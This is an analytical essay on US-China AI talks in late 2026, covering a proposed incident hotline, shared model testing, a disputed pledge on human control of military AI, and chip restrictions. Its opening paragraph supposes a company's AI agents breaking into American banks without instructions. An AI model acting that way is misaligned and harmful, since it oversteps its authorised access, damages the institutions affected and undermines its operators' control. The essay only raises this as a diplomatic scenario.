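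An incident channel could help in much the same way as a nuclear hotline. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into American banks without instructions, officials in Beijing could warn Washington before anyone mistook the break-in for an attack. But a government behind a real attack would give the same explanation. Americans would want to see the company's computer records, which Beijing might not want to share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

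Bessent expected the dialogue to go somewhat further and cover methods for testing advanced models before their release. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also says that neither side should have illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods could make both countries' models safer with little sacrifice. But a company that tests a model more carefully can still hurry to build the next one. Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents rebuffed calls from American technology circles to slow development.

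In the model's terms, both governments are trying to make accidents less harmful while continuing to race. This is worth doing and requires almost no trust, but it could make racing look safer than it is.

After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in 2024. But Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" at one point and of "major" military operations at others, and the second version would still allow an autonomous drone to kill a soldier. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, but the account includes no agreement about military decisions. It is hard to know what either government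 has promised until they publish a common text.

The United States and China were also still in dispute over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left this dispute unresolved, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to strain relations. The presidents discussed AI safety anyway, which fits the commission's advice against linkage, at least while the talks require neither of them to give up much.

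The war in Ukraine had little visible effect on any of this. Trump and Bessent's public objections were about American leadership and Chinese behaviour, and neither cited Russia's broken promises as a reason to avoid an agreement with China. Putin was also in Shenzhen, for what CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) called a rare face-to-face meeting of the three presidents. The Straits Times reported that they ended it by calling for world peace and fewer nuclear weapons.

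The dialogue is only a mild test of how much the war has damaged cooperation, because nobody has yet asked Washington or Beijing to rely on the other for anything important. A limit on AI training would require such reliance, but neither government announced it as a subject for the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as their main unfinished business.
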